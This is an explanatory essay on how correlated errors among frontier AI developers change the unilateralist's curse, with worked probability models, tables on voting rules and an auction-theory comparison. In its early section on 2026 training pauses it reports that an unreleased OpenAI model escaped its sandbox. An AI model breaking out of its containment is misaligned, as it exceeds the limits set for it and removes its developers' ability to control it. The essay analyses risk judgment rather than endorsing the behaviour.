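# Correlated errors in how AI developers estimate risk

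## What does the unilateralist's curse assume about independent judgment?

Correlated errors are mistakes that several people or organisations share because they relied on the same information or reasoned in the same way. They matter for artificial intelligence because several companies can build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and each judges for itself whether its next system is safe enough to train or release. If only one company misjudges the danger, the others may see what it missed, but a mistake they all share is harder to notice because their agreement looks like confirmation.

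The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several well-meaning agents can take a step alone. The group then takes the step too often, because the agent with the most optimistic estimate decides. The standard model of the curse assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which may well not be true of AI developers.

### A choice that each developer makes alone

A developer first pretrains a model, a long computation that teaches it to predict text. The developer then trains it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and finally releases it. At each stage somebody has to judge whether continuing does more good than harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run, which implies that even the decision to keep training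 is a judgment about risk.

Two of the leading American companies made such judgments in 2026, separately and for different reasons. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused frontier training efforts in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had forced it to. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the company wanted better security and better alignment (roughly, getting a model to do what its makers intend). He considered six weeks a lot to give up because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

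One company's pause does not bind the others. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". In its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI asked for limits on superintelligence but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". If four companies hold back from a dangerous step and a fifth takes it, the world still has to live with the result.

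### The model

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a simple formal model of situations in which any one of several actors can do something that affects everyone. In one of its examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols. Nineteen judge it unwise, but the twentieth sprays. A historical case is the release of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released them there in the mid-nineteenth century, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who expected "little harm" from a dozen or two.

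Suppose N agents are each deciding whether to take the same step. The step's true value, V*, is its net value to everyone, so nobody should take it if V* is negative. Each agent's estimate equals V* plus an error d, and the agent takes the step if the estimate is above zero. The errors all follow the same probability distribution, F, where F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. They are also independent, so learning that one agent has overrated the step doesn't help predict whether another has.

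When V* is negative, an agent goes wrong if its error exceeds −V*, the amount that would lift the estimate above zero. The chance of that is 1 − F(−V*). For the group to stay out of trouble every agent has to avoid the mistake, and because the errors are independent the chances of avoiding it multiply, F(−V*) times itself N times over. The chance that at least one agent wrongly proceeds is what remains:

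P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

The exponent N is the independence assumption in symbols. Without independence the chances do not simply multiply, and the formula fails.

Suppose errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and V* = −1, so that the harm is about the size of a typical error. F(1) is roughly 0.84, so a lone agent takes the bad step about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent takes it rises to 29% with two agents, 40% with three, 58% with five and 82% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues say that it passes 50% at four agents, but the exact figure is 49.9%. They also prove that the chance approaches 100% as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit too small to make the step look good.

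Each agent in this example is unbiased, as likely to be too cautious as too optimistic. The group still leans toward acting because one yes is enough. If the step were good, with V* = +1, the group would miss it only if all five agents were pessimistic enough to say no, which happens about once in ten thousand cases. Extra agents therefore add very little benefit when the step is good, but they add a lot of danger when it is bad.

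Bostrom and colleagues call the curse, in a sense, the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result that a large group of moderately competent people with uncorrelated errors tends to be right on average. Averaging cancels these errors, while picking the highest estimate selects for overestimates. With five agents and the errors just described, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 above the true value, so a step worth −1 typically looks mildly beneficial to the most optimistic agent.

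The same arithmetic produces what economists call the winner's curse in auctions. If bidders estimate an object's worth with independent errors, the winner tends to be someone who overestimated it and so pays too much. The more bidders there are, the more likely it is that at least one has made a large overestimate.

The model also assumes, separately from independence, that agents care only about the common good and that the value of the step does not depend on who takes it. AI companies have revenue at stake, and a company may think the technology safer in its own hands than in a rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the curse's name to an effect of this belief, in which an actor who trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has more reason to rush the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be. This effect comes from motives and mutual distrust,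 and it can make a race worse regardless of how developers' errors are related. The question of correlated errors would remain even if every developer cared only about the common good.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy called the principle of conformity. Agents who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by enough to lift the curse. The principle also covers the reverse case, where any one member can block a good step, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to comply, and much of the effectiveness of all three depends on agents judging independently.

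Agents can deliberate, sharing data and reasoning until their estimates converge. In the five-agent case, if everyone acted on the average of their estimates, the chance of taking the bad step would fall from 58% to just over 1%, because independent errors largely cancel. Bostrom and colleagues are cautious about how often this is feasible. Communication takes time, the information may itself be dangerous to spread, and people who have heard all the same facts often still disagree.

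An agent who cannot talk to the others can still revise its estimate of the step's value by assuming that its initial estimate is the highest in the group, because its choice matters only in that case. Careful bidders at auctions lower their bids for a similar reason. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far above zero an estimate should be before an agent acts, assuming that the step's true value, V*, comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. With the threshold at 1 rather than 0, at least one of four agents would take a step worth −1 about 9% of the time, instead of half the time.

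*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse afflicts only naive agents, who act on their own impression without considering that their choice matters only if nobody else acts. Suppose that five researchers each have an impression that is right 75% of the time, and that good and bad outcomes are equally likely beforehand. One researcher has a favourable impression. If the other four would act on a favourable impression, their inaction means that all four have unfavourable ones, and the chance that the step is good drops to about 4%. (The others can reason the same way and hold back even when their impressions are favourable. In the equilibrium that the post derives, agents with a favourable impression act only some of the time, about 15% when there are fifteen agents.) The 4% figure treats the four colleagues' impressions as separate pieces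 of evidence. If all four had read the same misleading report, their impressions together would be worth little more than one. A commenter on the post wrote that "it all goes out the window" when the noise in private information is not independent.

The remaining option is to defer in action while keeping one's own opinion, or as Bostrom and colleagues put it, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest agent decide, lowers the chance of a bad step in the five-agent case to 16%, the same as for a lone agent. A majority vote lowers it to about 3%. Where no vote is possible, agents can imagine one and act only if they expect to win it. Groups can also set up a procedure where none exists, as American molecular biologists did in 1974, when they suspended recombinant DNA research until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 could agree on guidelines.

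Developers can also defer to an institution that already has authority. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). But Bostrom and colleagues point out that deferring to national authorities can recreate the curse among nations, with the most optimistic one deciding for all. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a version of this problem: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

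### What the authors conceded about dependence

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas knew that real agents do not err independently, and they discussed this most fully in the notes to an earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (2013). One note on optimism bias says that if typical estimates run above the truth, even a single agent may well take a harmful step, and that this is "unrelated to the curse". The distinction is sound, since in the example above a bias of +1 would raise a lone developer's chance of going wrong from 16% to 50%. But it means that a result about the number of agents leaves out a danger that could be larger than the one it measures.

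In another note on the adjusted threshold, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that in actual cases the other agents are likely to have different starting beliefs and "non-independent information". They say the equations could account for this, but the model would be far more complex, and they do not build it. The thresholds of 0.54 and 1 therefore hold for agents who know that their errors are independent and that everyone else is applying the same rule, and no AI developer knows either of these things about its competitors.

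"The Unilateralist's Curse" is more explicit about independence when it discusses voting. Both versions state in the main text that a majority vote will tend to reduce systematic bias in the group provided that individual biases are "at least partially independent of one another". A note in the working paper cites a 1992 result by the political scientist Krishna Ladha that a certain level of correlation between votes does not harm a majority's performance. Neither version examines how much correlation is tolerable or how much exists among AI developers.

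The working paper discusses correlation at greater length only in answer to a different objection, that much of what people now count as progress came from mavericks whom a principle of conformity would have restrained. Bostrom and colleagues reply that unilateral action might have been irrational and still have paid off by luck. Luck is a more plausible explanation for centuries of success if the outcomes were correlated, because the many ventures then amounted in effect to one large bet on science and innovation, and a single bet can easily succeed by chance. Their argument is about outcomes, but the same reasoning is less reassuring when applied to estimates, because five favourable risk assessments that rest on a single premise may be worth little more than one.

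Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argued that although courts, regulators and treaties catch many mistakes, the curse still matters in practice for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He gave future AI as a case of all three. Rare disasters leave little data, he argued, so assessments of them depend heavily on models, and different actors will therefore reach very different views. That conclusion holds only if the actors use different models. Actors with little data could just as well all rely on the few methods available, in which case their views would be close together and wrong in the same direction. Armstrong's own example is closer to this second case. When critics challenged researchers who were making flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them, the researchers relied partly on reviews by colleagues with "closely aligned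 priorities".

A developer's error can be split into two parts. The idiosyncratic error is peculiar to that developer and independent of the others' errors, such as an error caused by a misconfigured test. The common error is the part that all developers share on a given question, for instance because they all ran the same test and it missed something. A common error that persistently points one way, such as towards underestimating danger, is a field-wide bias. The 2016 model contains only idiosyncratic error. Adding common error makes it rarer for one developer to be the only optimist, but it also makes voting and averaging estimates less effective at catching mistakes.

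## What happens to the curse when developers' errors are correlated?

The original model can take in common error with one change to the way it describes an estimate. Write developer i's estimate of a step's value as

estimate_i = V* + b + σ(√ρ·C + √(1−ρ)·ε_i)

V* is the true value, as before, and b is the field-wide bias, which is positive if developers tend to overrate steps. The rest is random error with standard deviation σ. C and ε_i are both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On any given question, all developers share the same C, but each has its own ε_i. The error correlation, ρ, runs from 0 to 1 and sets the mix of shared and individual error.

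The square roots keep the total constant. Variances of independent quantities add up, and here they are σ²ρ for the common part and σ²(1−ρ) for the idiosyncratic part, which always sum to σ². So ρ is the share of random error variance that all developers have in common, and it is also the correlation between any two developers' errors. (Their estimates may be more closely correlated than that across many questions, because competent developers agree whenever they are both right.)

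Suppose five developers are checking whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If all five habitually stop testing too early, that habit contributes to b. If they all use a question set that omits the one laboratory step at which this model excels, the resulting error is C. Nobody could tell b from C on a single question, because both shift all five estimates in the same direction. They can be distinguished only over many questions, where C makes developers too cautious about as often as too optimistic and b does not.

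*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses the same mixture of a common and a separate term to study AI models that vote on proposals. Credit risk analysts call this mixture the Vasicek model and use it to estimate how many loans will default together.

### The chance that someone proceeds

Correlated errors break the multiplication rule behind the original formula, but the rule still works once C is known. Fix C at some value c. The only randomness left is in the ε terms, which are independent. A developer proceeds if its estimate is above zero, and the chance of that is

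p(c) = Φ[(V* + b + σ√ρ·c) / (σ√(1−ρ))]

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. All N developers hold back with probability (1 − p(c))^N. Averaging over the possible values of c, each weighted by the normal density φ(c), gives the chance that at least one proceeds:

P(someone) = 1 − ∫ (1 − p(c))^N φ(c) dc

The chance that all the developers proceed is ∫ p(c)^N φ(c) dc. When ρ is 0, C drops out and the first formula reduces to Bostrom and colleagues' formula.

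Suppose five developers are considering a bad step, with V* = −1, σ = 1, b = 0 and ρ = 0.5. If C = −1, so that the common error leans towards caution, each developer has a 0.8% chance of proceeding, and the chance that at least one does is 4%. These chances are 8% and 34% at C = 0, 34% and 87% at C = +1, and 72% and almost 100% at C = +2. Averaged over the distribution of C, the chance that at least one developer proceeds is 41%, compared with 58% for independent errors.

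Numerical integration gives these results for five developers and a step worth −1:

| Error correlation (ρ) | Someone proceeds, b = 0 | All five proceed, b = 0 | Someone proceeds, b = +1 | All five proceed, b = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 0.01% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 0.25 | 49.5% | 0.3% | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 1.5% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| 0.75 | 32.5% | 4.4% | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| 0.9 | 25.8% | 8.0% | 64.7% | 35.3% |
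| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

When five developers have identical errors, they all make the same decision. In the unbiased case, this lowers the chance that someone takes the bad step from 58% to 16%, the same as for a lone developer.

Correlation makes developers' errors fall on the same questions more often, which lowers the chance that at least one developer errs on a given question. Suppose developers never err on half of all questions and each have a 32% chance of erring on the other half. Each developer still errs 16% of the time overall, but the chance of at least one error drops from 58% to 43%. Li and Hai prove that for any group of two or more, and any individual error rate strictly between 0 and 1, raising ρ lowers the chance that at least one member approves and raises the chance that all of them do.

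The curse weakens slowly at first as correlation rises. Having five developers instead of one raises the chance that someone proceeds by 42 percentage points when errors are independent, by about 25 at ρ = 0.5, and by 10 even at ρ = 0.9. The curse comes from the gap between the most optimistic developer's estimate and the average one. That gap shrinks in proportion to √(1−ρ), from 1.16σ at ρ = 0 to 0.82σ at 0.5 and 0.37σ at 0.9, so errors have to be very nearly identical before the curse goes away. Adding developers can also make it stronger again. At ρ = 0.5, going from five developers to ten raises the chance that someone proceeds from 41% to 54%, and the chance keeps rising towards certainty as the group grows, though more slowly than with independent errors.

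### Correlation leaves the bias in place

The right-hand half of the table adds a field-wide bias of +1, just enough to make a step worth −1 look neutral to the typical developer. With independent errors, at least one of the five will almost certainly go ahead. With identical errors, the chance is 50%, the same as for a lone developer with that bias. Correlation again removes the risk that comes from having several developers, but not the risk that comes from the bias itself.

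Developers can also be biased towards pessimism. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues mention, as a possibly rare case, that the curse might usefully offset this bias. In the extended model, correlation would reduce this benefit. Suppose b = −1 and the step is a good one, worth +1, so that it looks neutral to the typical developer. All five developers would pass it up only 3% of the time if their errors were independent, since at least one would probably be optimistic enough to act, but half the time if their errors were identical.

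Correlated errors also make it more likely that every developer rejects a good step, even if their estimates are unbiased. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the chance that nobody takes a step worth +1 equals the chance that everybody takes a step worth −1. It rises from 0.01% at ρ = 0 to 1.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 16% at ρ = 1. Li and Hai connect this to work by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz on how organisations screen projects. An organisation in which any one member can approve a project is good at rescuing worthwhile ideas that others have rejected, but less so when members' errors are correlated.

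Correlated errors are still better on balance if one developer's mistake is enough to cause all the harm. Suppose steps worth +1 and −1 are equally common. Five unbiased developers with independent errors would gain an average of about 0.21 per step, because they would take nearly all the good steps and more than half of the bad ones. With identical errors, they would gain about 0.34.

### Replacing separate errors or adding to them

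All these figures hold σ fixed, which assumes that common error replaces an equal amount of idiosyncratic error. In practice, common error may add to idiosyncratic error instead. Suppose that five developers with independent errors start to rely on a shared test, which adds a common error as large as the ones they already have. σ rises from 1 to about 1.41 and ρ from 0 to 0.5. Each developer's chance of taking the bad step rises from 16% to 24%. The chance that at least one of the five takes it falls only from 58% to 55%, so correlation brings hardly any of the benefit that the table seems to show. The chance that all five take it rises from 0.01% to 3.5%.

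A shared method can also work in the developers' favour. If ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1, and every developer adopts a standard procedure that removes all idiosyncratic error but leaves the common error unchanged, σ drops to 0.71 and ρ rises to 1. The chance that at least one developer proceeds falls from 41% to 8%, although whenever one errs, the other four now err too.

A measured correlation of, say, 0.8 could be good or bad news, depending on how large the errors are and whether developers tend to overestimate or underestimate risk.

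### When everyone errs together

On average, 0.79 of the five developers take the bad step whatever the value of ρ, because each has a 16% chance of doing so and the average is the sum of those chances. Correlation changes how the mistakes are distributed. When at least one developer proceeds, the average number proceeding is 1.4 if errors are independent, 1.9 at ρ = 0.5, and five at ρ = 1. The chance that all five go wrong, given in the last column of the unbiased half of the table, rises from one in ten thousand at ρ = 0 to about one in six at ρ = 1.

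The normal distribution may well understate this danger at moderate correlations. Suppose that all five developers share a blind spot on 5% of questions and always proceed on those, while their errors on the rest are independent. If a lone developer's overall risk is still 16%, the chance that at least one takes the bad step is 48%, close to the table's figure for ρ = 0.25. But the chance that all five take it is 5%, about sixteen times the table's 0.3%. A single value of ρ doesn't capture this difference, and rare, complete blind spots would be hard to find by comparing developers' judgments on ordinary questions.

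### Is it lucky that AI companies work alike?

Some people who write about AI safety think it is safer for companies to build AI in similar ways. The leading companies all train large neural networks, mostly variants of a design called the transformer, on much the same text from the internet. The argument is that if four companies use the same method, disaster follows only if that method is dangerous, whereas if they use four different methods, any one of them could cause it. If each method has an independent 10% chance of proving catastrophic, the risk is 10% with one shared method and 34% with four different ones. Similarity also helps safety researchers, who can study one kind of system instead of several.

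A related argument appears in debates over merging AI projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discussed whether to centralise Western work on artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. A natural argument for centralising is that each project adds another chance of a very bad outcome, so the world should have as few projects as possible. Companies with identical methods would partly achieve this without merging, because their projects would be less independent of one another.

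The argument from luck concerns what the technology does, though, while the unilateralist's curse concerns what developers believe about it. Either can be correlated across developers without the other. Four companies could build near-identical systems and still disagree about whether to release them, in which case the most optimistic company decides. Or they could build four quite different systems and check them all with the same inadequate test. The second case is worse, because the test would pass all four systems and each would then be a separate gamble. Similar risk assessment doesn't provide the similar technology that the argument from luck needs, so it has to be judged by its own effects.

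The net result of those effects depends on how the harm comes about. In some cases one developer's mistake is enough. If a company publishes instructions for making a pathogen, or loses control of a system that nobody can then contain, it hardly matters whether its competitors would have done the same. The relevant column is the chance that someone errs, and similarity lowers it as long as the shared method doesn't add a large bias. Five developers with identical errors and a bias of about 1.2 times their typical random error are as likely to produce a mistake as five independent, unbiased ones. With a larger bias, they are more likely to produce one.

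In other cases the harm grows with the number of developers who err. If it grows in proportion, so that five faulty releases do five times the damage of one, the average harm is the same at every ρ, though at higher ρ it comes in rarer, larger episodes. But several failures at once may well do more harm than the same failures would separately. When hackers can exploit a flaw in one company's model, its customers can switch to another company's, unless every company's model is flawed too. If harm grows with the square of the number of developers who err, the average harm at ρ = 1 is about three times what it is at ρ = 0.

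In the simplest case, suppose the damage is the same if one to four developers take the bad step, and greater if all five do. Without bias, identical errors are better than independent ones as long as the damage when all five take the step is less than about 3.6 times the damage when fewer do. With a bias of +1, this threshold drops to 2. The more optimistic the field is, the less extra damage is needed to make identical errors worse than independent ones.

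In other cases, one sound judgment is enough to prevent the harm. A developer that sees the danger might publish convincing evidence of it, persuade a regulator to step in, or find a safer method that the others can copy. With a bias of +1, the chance that at least one of the five developers declines to proceed is 97% if their errors are independent and 50% if they are identical. The chance is lower with identical errors because if one developer misjudges the danger, they all do, and none is left to prevent the harm. Some defenders of having several AI projects make a similar point about technical solutions, which only one project needs to find. It is doubtful, though, that one careful company could hold back the rest, since its evidence might be ambiguous and its rivals would have commercial reasons to discount it.

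A shared mistake can be easier to correct once someone notices it, because the first company to suffer the consequences learns something that applies to all the others, and the same fix may work for everyone. This requires that the first failure be survivable and visible, and that the others have not already acted. Companies a few months apart might have time to learn from one another's accidents, but if the damage is hidden or slow to appear, all of them could take the same step before the first one discovers what went wrong.

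## How many independent judgments do several developers amount to?

A group's effective number of judgments is the number of independent estimates that would have the same effect. Five developers count as one judgment about risk if they always make the same mistakes, five if their errors are independent, and somewhere in between if their errors are partly correlated. The number also depends on how the estimates are used. The same five developers can count as fewer than two judgments if they average their estimates, but more than three if any one of them can go ahead alone.

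### Averaging the estimates

Under the model with common error, the average of N developers' estimates is

average = V* + b + σ√ρ·C + σ√(1−ρ)·ε̄

where ε̄ is the mean of their N idiosyncratic terms. Averaging does nothing to the shared C. The ε terms are independent, so they partly cancel, and the variance of their mean is 1/N. Adding the two variances gives

variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/N)

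The average of n independent estimates would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, five developers amount to 5/3, or about 1.67, independent judgments. The second developer raises the effective number from 1 to 1.33, the third to 1.5, and the fifth adds only 0.07. Ten developers amount to 1.82. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2 here, however many developers are added.

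In an early study of this problem, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that the upper bounds on the precision of dependent sources "tend to be remarkably low", and that the value of each further source to a decision-maker can fall quickly. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to give the number of correlated judgments that would match n₀ independent ones, which is n₀(1−ρ)/(1−n₀ρ). At ρ = 0.25, it takes nine developers to match three independent ones, and no number of developers can match four. The formula has also become a standard measure for panels of AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used it to calculate that nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

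An assessor from outside the group can add far more than another member would. Suppose a sixth assessor is as accurate as each of the five developers but shares none of their common error. The best weighted average of all six amounts to 2.67 independent judgments, whereas adding any number of developers like the first five would never bring the total above 2.

### The curse outlasts the benefit of pooling

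At ρ = 0.5 the chance that at least one of five unbiased developers takes a step worth −1 is 41.4%. A lone developer holds back 84.1% of the time, so n independent developers would produce the same risk if

1 − 0.841^n = 0.414

which gives n ≈ 3.1. Repeating the calculation at other correlations gives the following effective numbers for five developers:

| Error correlation (ρ) | If they average their estimates | If any one can proceed |
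|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 3.1 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Higher numbers are better in the middle column and worse in the right-hand one. In this example, correlation reduces the value of pooling faster than it weakens the curse. If the five developers acted on their average, they would take the bad step just over 1% of the time with independent errors and about 10% of the time at ρ = 0.5, compared with 16% for a lone developer. At that correlation, pooling has lost nearly 60% of its advantage over a single judgment, while the extra danger from having five developers instead of one has fallen by only about 40%.

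The reason is that the two effects depend on idiosyncratic error in different ways. Averaging removes a fixed share of the idiosyncratic variance, so the variance it removes shrinks in proportion to 1−ρ. The curse comes from the gap between the highest estimate and the average, which shrinks only in proportion to √(1−ρ). At ρ = 0.5, averaging removes half as much variance as it would with independent errors, but 71% of the gap remains.

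For the same group of developers, the figure of 3.1 changes with the value of the step and any field-wide bias. It falls to 2.6 if a field-wide bias of +1 makes the step look neutral, and rises to 3.8 for a step worth −2 with no bias. Correlation therefore offers relatively little protection against the worst steps. An error big enough to make such a step look good is rare, and at moderate correlations two developers seldom make one on the same question.

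Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, found a similar split when they gave language models order-of-magnitude estimation problems. A single answer was within a factor of ten of the truth 32% of the time. Averaging thirty answers from the same model raised this only to 33%, because the answers mostly missed in the same direction. But they varied enough that at least one of the thirty was within a factor of ten 57% of the time.

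### Majority votes under a common factor

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a group whose members vote independently and are each right with the same probability p, greater than one half. As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right rises towards 1. With p = 0.8, a majority of five is right 94% of the time and a majority of eleven 99%. This happens because the share of correct votes settles near 80% in larger groups, which makes it less likely to fall below half.

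Secret ballots do not make votes independent in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that even people who never influence one another can cast correlated votes because they share evidence, concepts and methods. Fixing these common causes can make the votes independent, just as fixing C did for the developers' decisions. But the voters may then no longer be competent. A judge who is right 80% of the time overall may be wrong more often than right when every witness is a convincing liar. In such cases, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches 1 as the group grows.

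This explains why correlated majorities have a limit. In a very large group the idiosyncratic errors no longer affect the result, so the majority errs exactly when C is bad enough to give each member less than an even chance of being right. If the members' errors have a correlation of ρ, that happens when √ρ·C exceeds Φ⁻¹(p), the size of error needed to turn a right vote into a wrong one. Li and Hai therefore obtain, for an infinite majority,

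error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

If p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.58, about the average measured between AI models from different families, the error with infinitely many judges is Φ(−0.842/0.762) = Φ(−1.105), or about 13%. One judge errs 20% of the time, so adding judges removes at most about a third of the error. Li and Hai also prove that no other way of combining the votes can reduce the error to zero as long as some common error remains.

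### Requiring more than one approval

A majority vote is one of a family of rules under which a step goes ahead if at least k of n members approve. In the unilateralist's case, k = 1, and when unanimity is required, k = n. Under any of these rules, the k-th highest estimate determines whether the step goes ahead. Li and Hai separate the error in that estimate into a common part, which is the same for every k, and an idiosyncratic part, which depends on k. A stricter rule can make it harder for a bad step to pass, but it cannot remove the common error.

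For five unbiased developers, and steps worth −1 and +1, the rules perform as follows:

| Approvals needed | Bad step proceeds, ρ = 0 | Bad step proceeds, ρ = 0.5 | Good step blocked, ρ = 0 | Good step blocked, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 41.4% | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 21.1% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 10.6% | 3.1% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 4.7% | 18.1% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 57.8% | 41.4% |

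Correlation lowers the risk of a bad step only in the first row, where one approval is enough. When a step needs more than one approval, correlation raises the risk, because the same mistake can lead several members to approve. Li and Hai's analysis of small correlations implies that this happens whenever a single member's error rate is below (k−1)/(n−1), which is 25% for two approvals out of five. A second approval is still worth requiring at ρ = 0.5 because it halves the risk, but it would cut the risk by more than two thirds if errors were independent.

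Approval by more members also doesn't always make a vote stronger evidence. Li and Hai allow errors to be more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, as they might be if dangerous systems tended to share a feature that everyone's tests missed. In one of their examples, with nine members, unanimous approval is weaker evidence that a proposal is good than approval by eight. When members judge a good proposal separately, at least one will often dissent, whereas a strong shared error can lead all nine to approve a bad one.

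### How much correlation a majority tolerates

Krishna Ladha's 1992 theorem guarantees a minimum level of accuracy without assuming normal distributions. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate it. Let p̄ be the members' average chance of being right, d = n(p̄ − ½) the amount by which the expected number of correct votes exceeds half the group, and s² the variance of that number. Positive correlation between votes raises s². The majority is then right with probability at least

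d² / (s² + d²)

In a very large group whose members are each right with probability p, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member if the correlation between votes is below ((p − ½)/p)². At p = 0.8, this limit is 0.14.

Ladha's limit isn't directly comparable with the 0.58 in Li and Hai's example, because Ladha's correlation is between yes-or-no votes and ρ is between the errors behind them. Votes are less correlated than the errors because a vote discards how strongly an estimate leans. At p = 0.8, a ρ of 0.58 corresponds to a vote correlation of about 0.35. This is still well above Ladha's limit, yet the majority in Li and Hai's model is wrong 13% of the time, compared with 20% for a single judge. Above the limit, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a majority beats a single judge, though a majority still can. For five judges with p = 0.8, the theorem guarantees no improvement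 even if their votes are independent, although a majority of them would then be right 94% of the time.

Ladha also showed that the majority of a group still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, if the average correlation between its members becomes small enough. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2016) extends this result to other voting rules and shows that it can hold in a large social network where most people are only distantly connected. The result seems unlikely to apply to a handful of AI companies that read the same research. Their situation is closer to one that Pivato attributes to Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in which everybody relies on a few fallible sources and even a huge crowd is no more reliable than those sources.

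Groups with the same individual accuracy and the same correlation between each pair of votes can also have very different majority accuracies, according to work by Serguei Kaniovski described in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026). For example, the five developers with a shared blind spot, discussed earlier, have the same individual error rate and the same pairwise correlation between decisions (0.28) as the normal model with ρ = 0.5. But a majority errs about 6% of the time with the blind spot and 11% in the normal model, even though all five err together more often with the blind spot. Where members differ in ability or influence, the pairwise correlation itself varies, and *Bridging Dependence* (2026) concludes that no universal threshold for a group's correlation can guarantee the jury theorem's success.

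### A bias that no correlation reveals

Neither the effective number nor the majority formula reflects a bias shared by the whole field. Variances and correlations measure how errors scatter around their mean, so adding the same amount to every estimate leaves σ and ρ unchanged. Five developers could have an effective number of five and still all be too optimistic by the same amount. Fortuna and Bertalanič write the mean squared error of an average as b² plus σ² divided by the effective number, where b is the shared bias. Adding judges or making their errors less correlated reduces the second term but not b².

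In the majority formula, bias affects the result only through p. If b = +1, a developer has an even chance of rejecting a step worth −1, so p is 0.5 and the formula gives a 50% error rate at every ρ. But anyone using the formula must already know p, and catastrophic risks offer few past outcomes for estimating it.

With a larger bias, pooling estimates makes the bad step more likely. If b = +1.5, a lone developer takes it 69% of the time. Five developers with independent errors who act on their average estimate take it 87% of the time, because averaging cancels out the occasional pessimistic error that would have stopped a lone developer.

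## What does auction theory say about correlated estimates?

The highest estimate also determines the outcome in many auctions. Economists have worked out how a bidder can correct for this without seeing anyone else's estimate, and a developer could do something similar. The size of the correction should depend on whether the estimates share an error.

### Bidding for an oil tract

Suppose several companies bid for the right to drill on the same stretch of seabed. The oil is worth about the same to all of them, but nobody knows how much there is. Each company does its own survey, estimates the amount of oil and submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Economists call this a common-value auction. Companies with high estimates tend to bid more, so the winner has usually overestimated the oil, a problem known as the winner's curse.

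If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10 million, the highest of two estimates is too high by an average of $5.6 million, the highest of four by $10.3 million, and the highest of ten by $15.4 million.

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described the winner's curse in 1971. According to Thaler (1988), *The Winner's Curse*, they had noticed that drilling in the Gulf of Mexico since 1950 had paid "something less than the local credit union". A later study of 1,223 leases sold there between 1954 and 1969 put the average loss at $192,128 per lease. Another team, using different assumptions, concluded that the industry had made money but that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by lowering all their bids; Texaco should have cut its bids to about a seventh of their actual size.

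A rational bidder avoids the winner's curse by considering, before it bids, what it would learn from winning. The economist Robert Wilson analyzed this rigorously in 1969, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) gives a simple version with two bidders. If both follow the same strategy and bid more when their estimates are higher, the winner can infer that the other estimate was lower. Each should therefore shade its bid, which means lowering it to reflect what the tract would be worth if its own estimate were the higher one.

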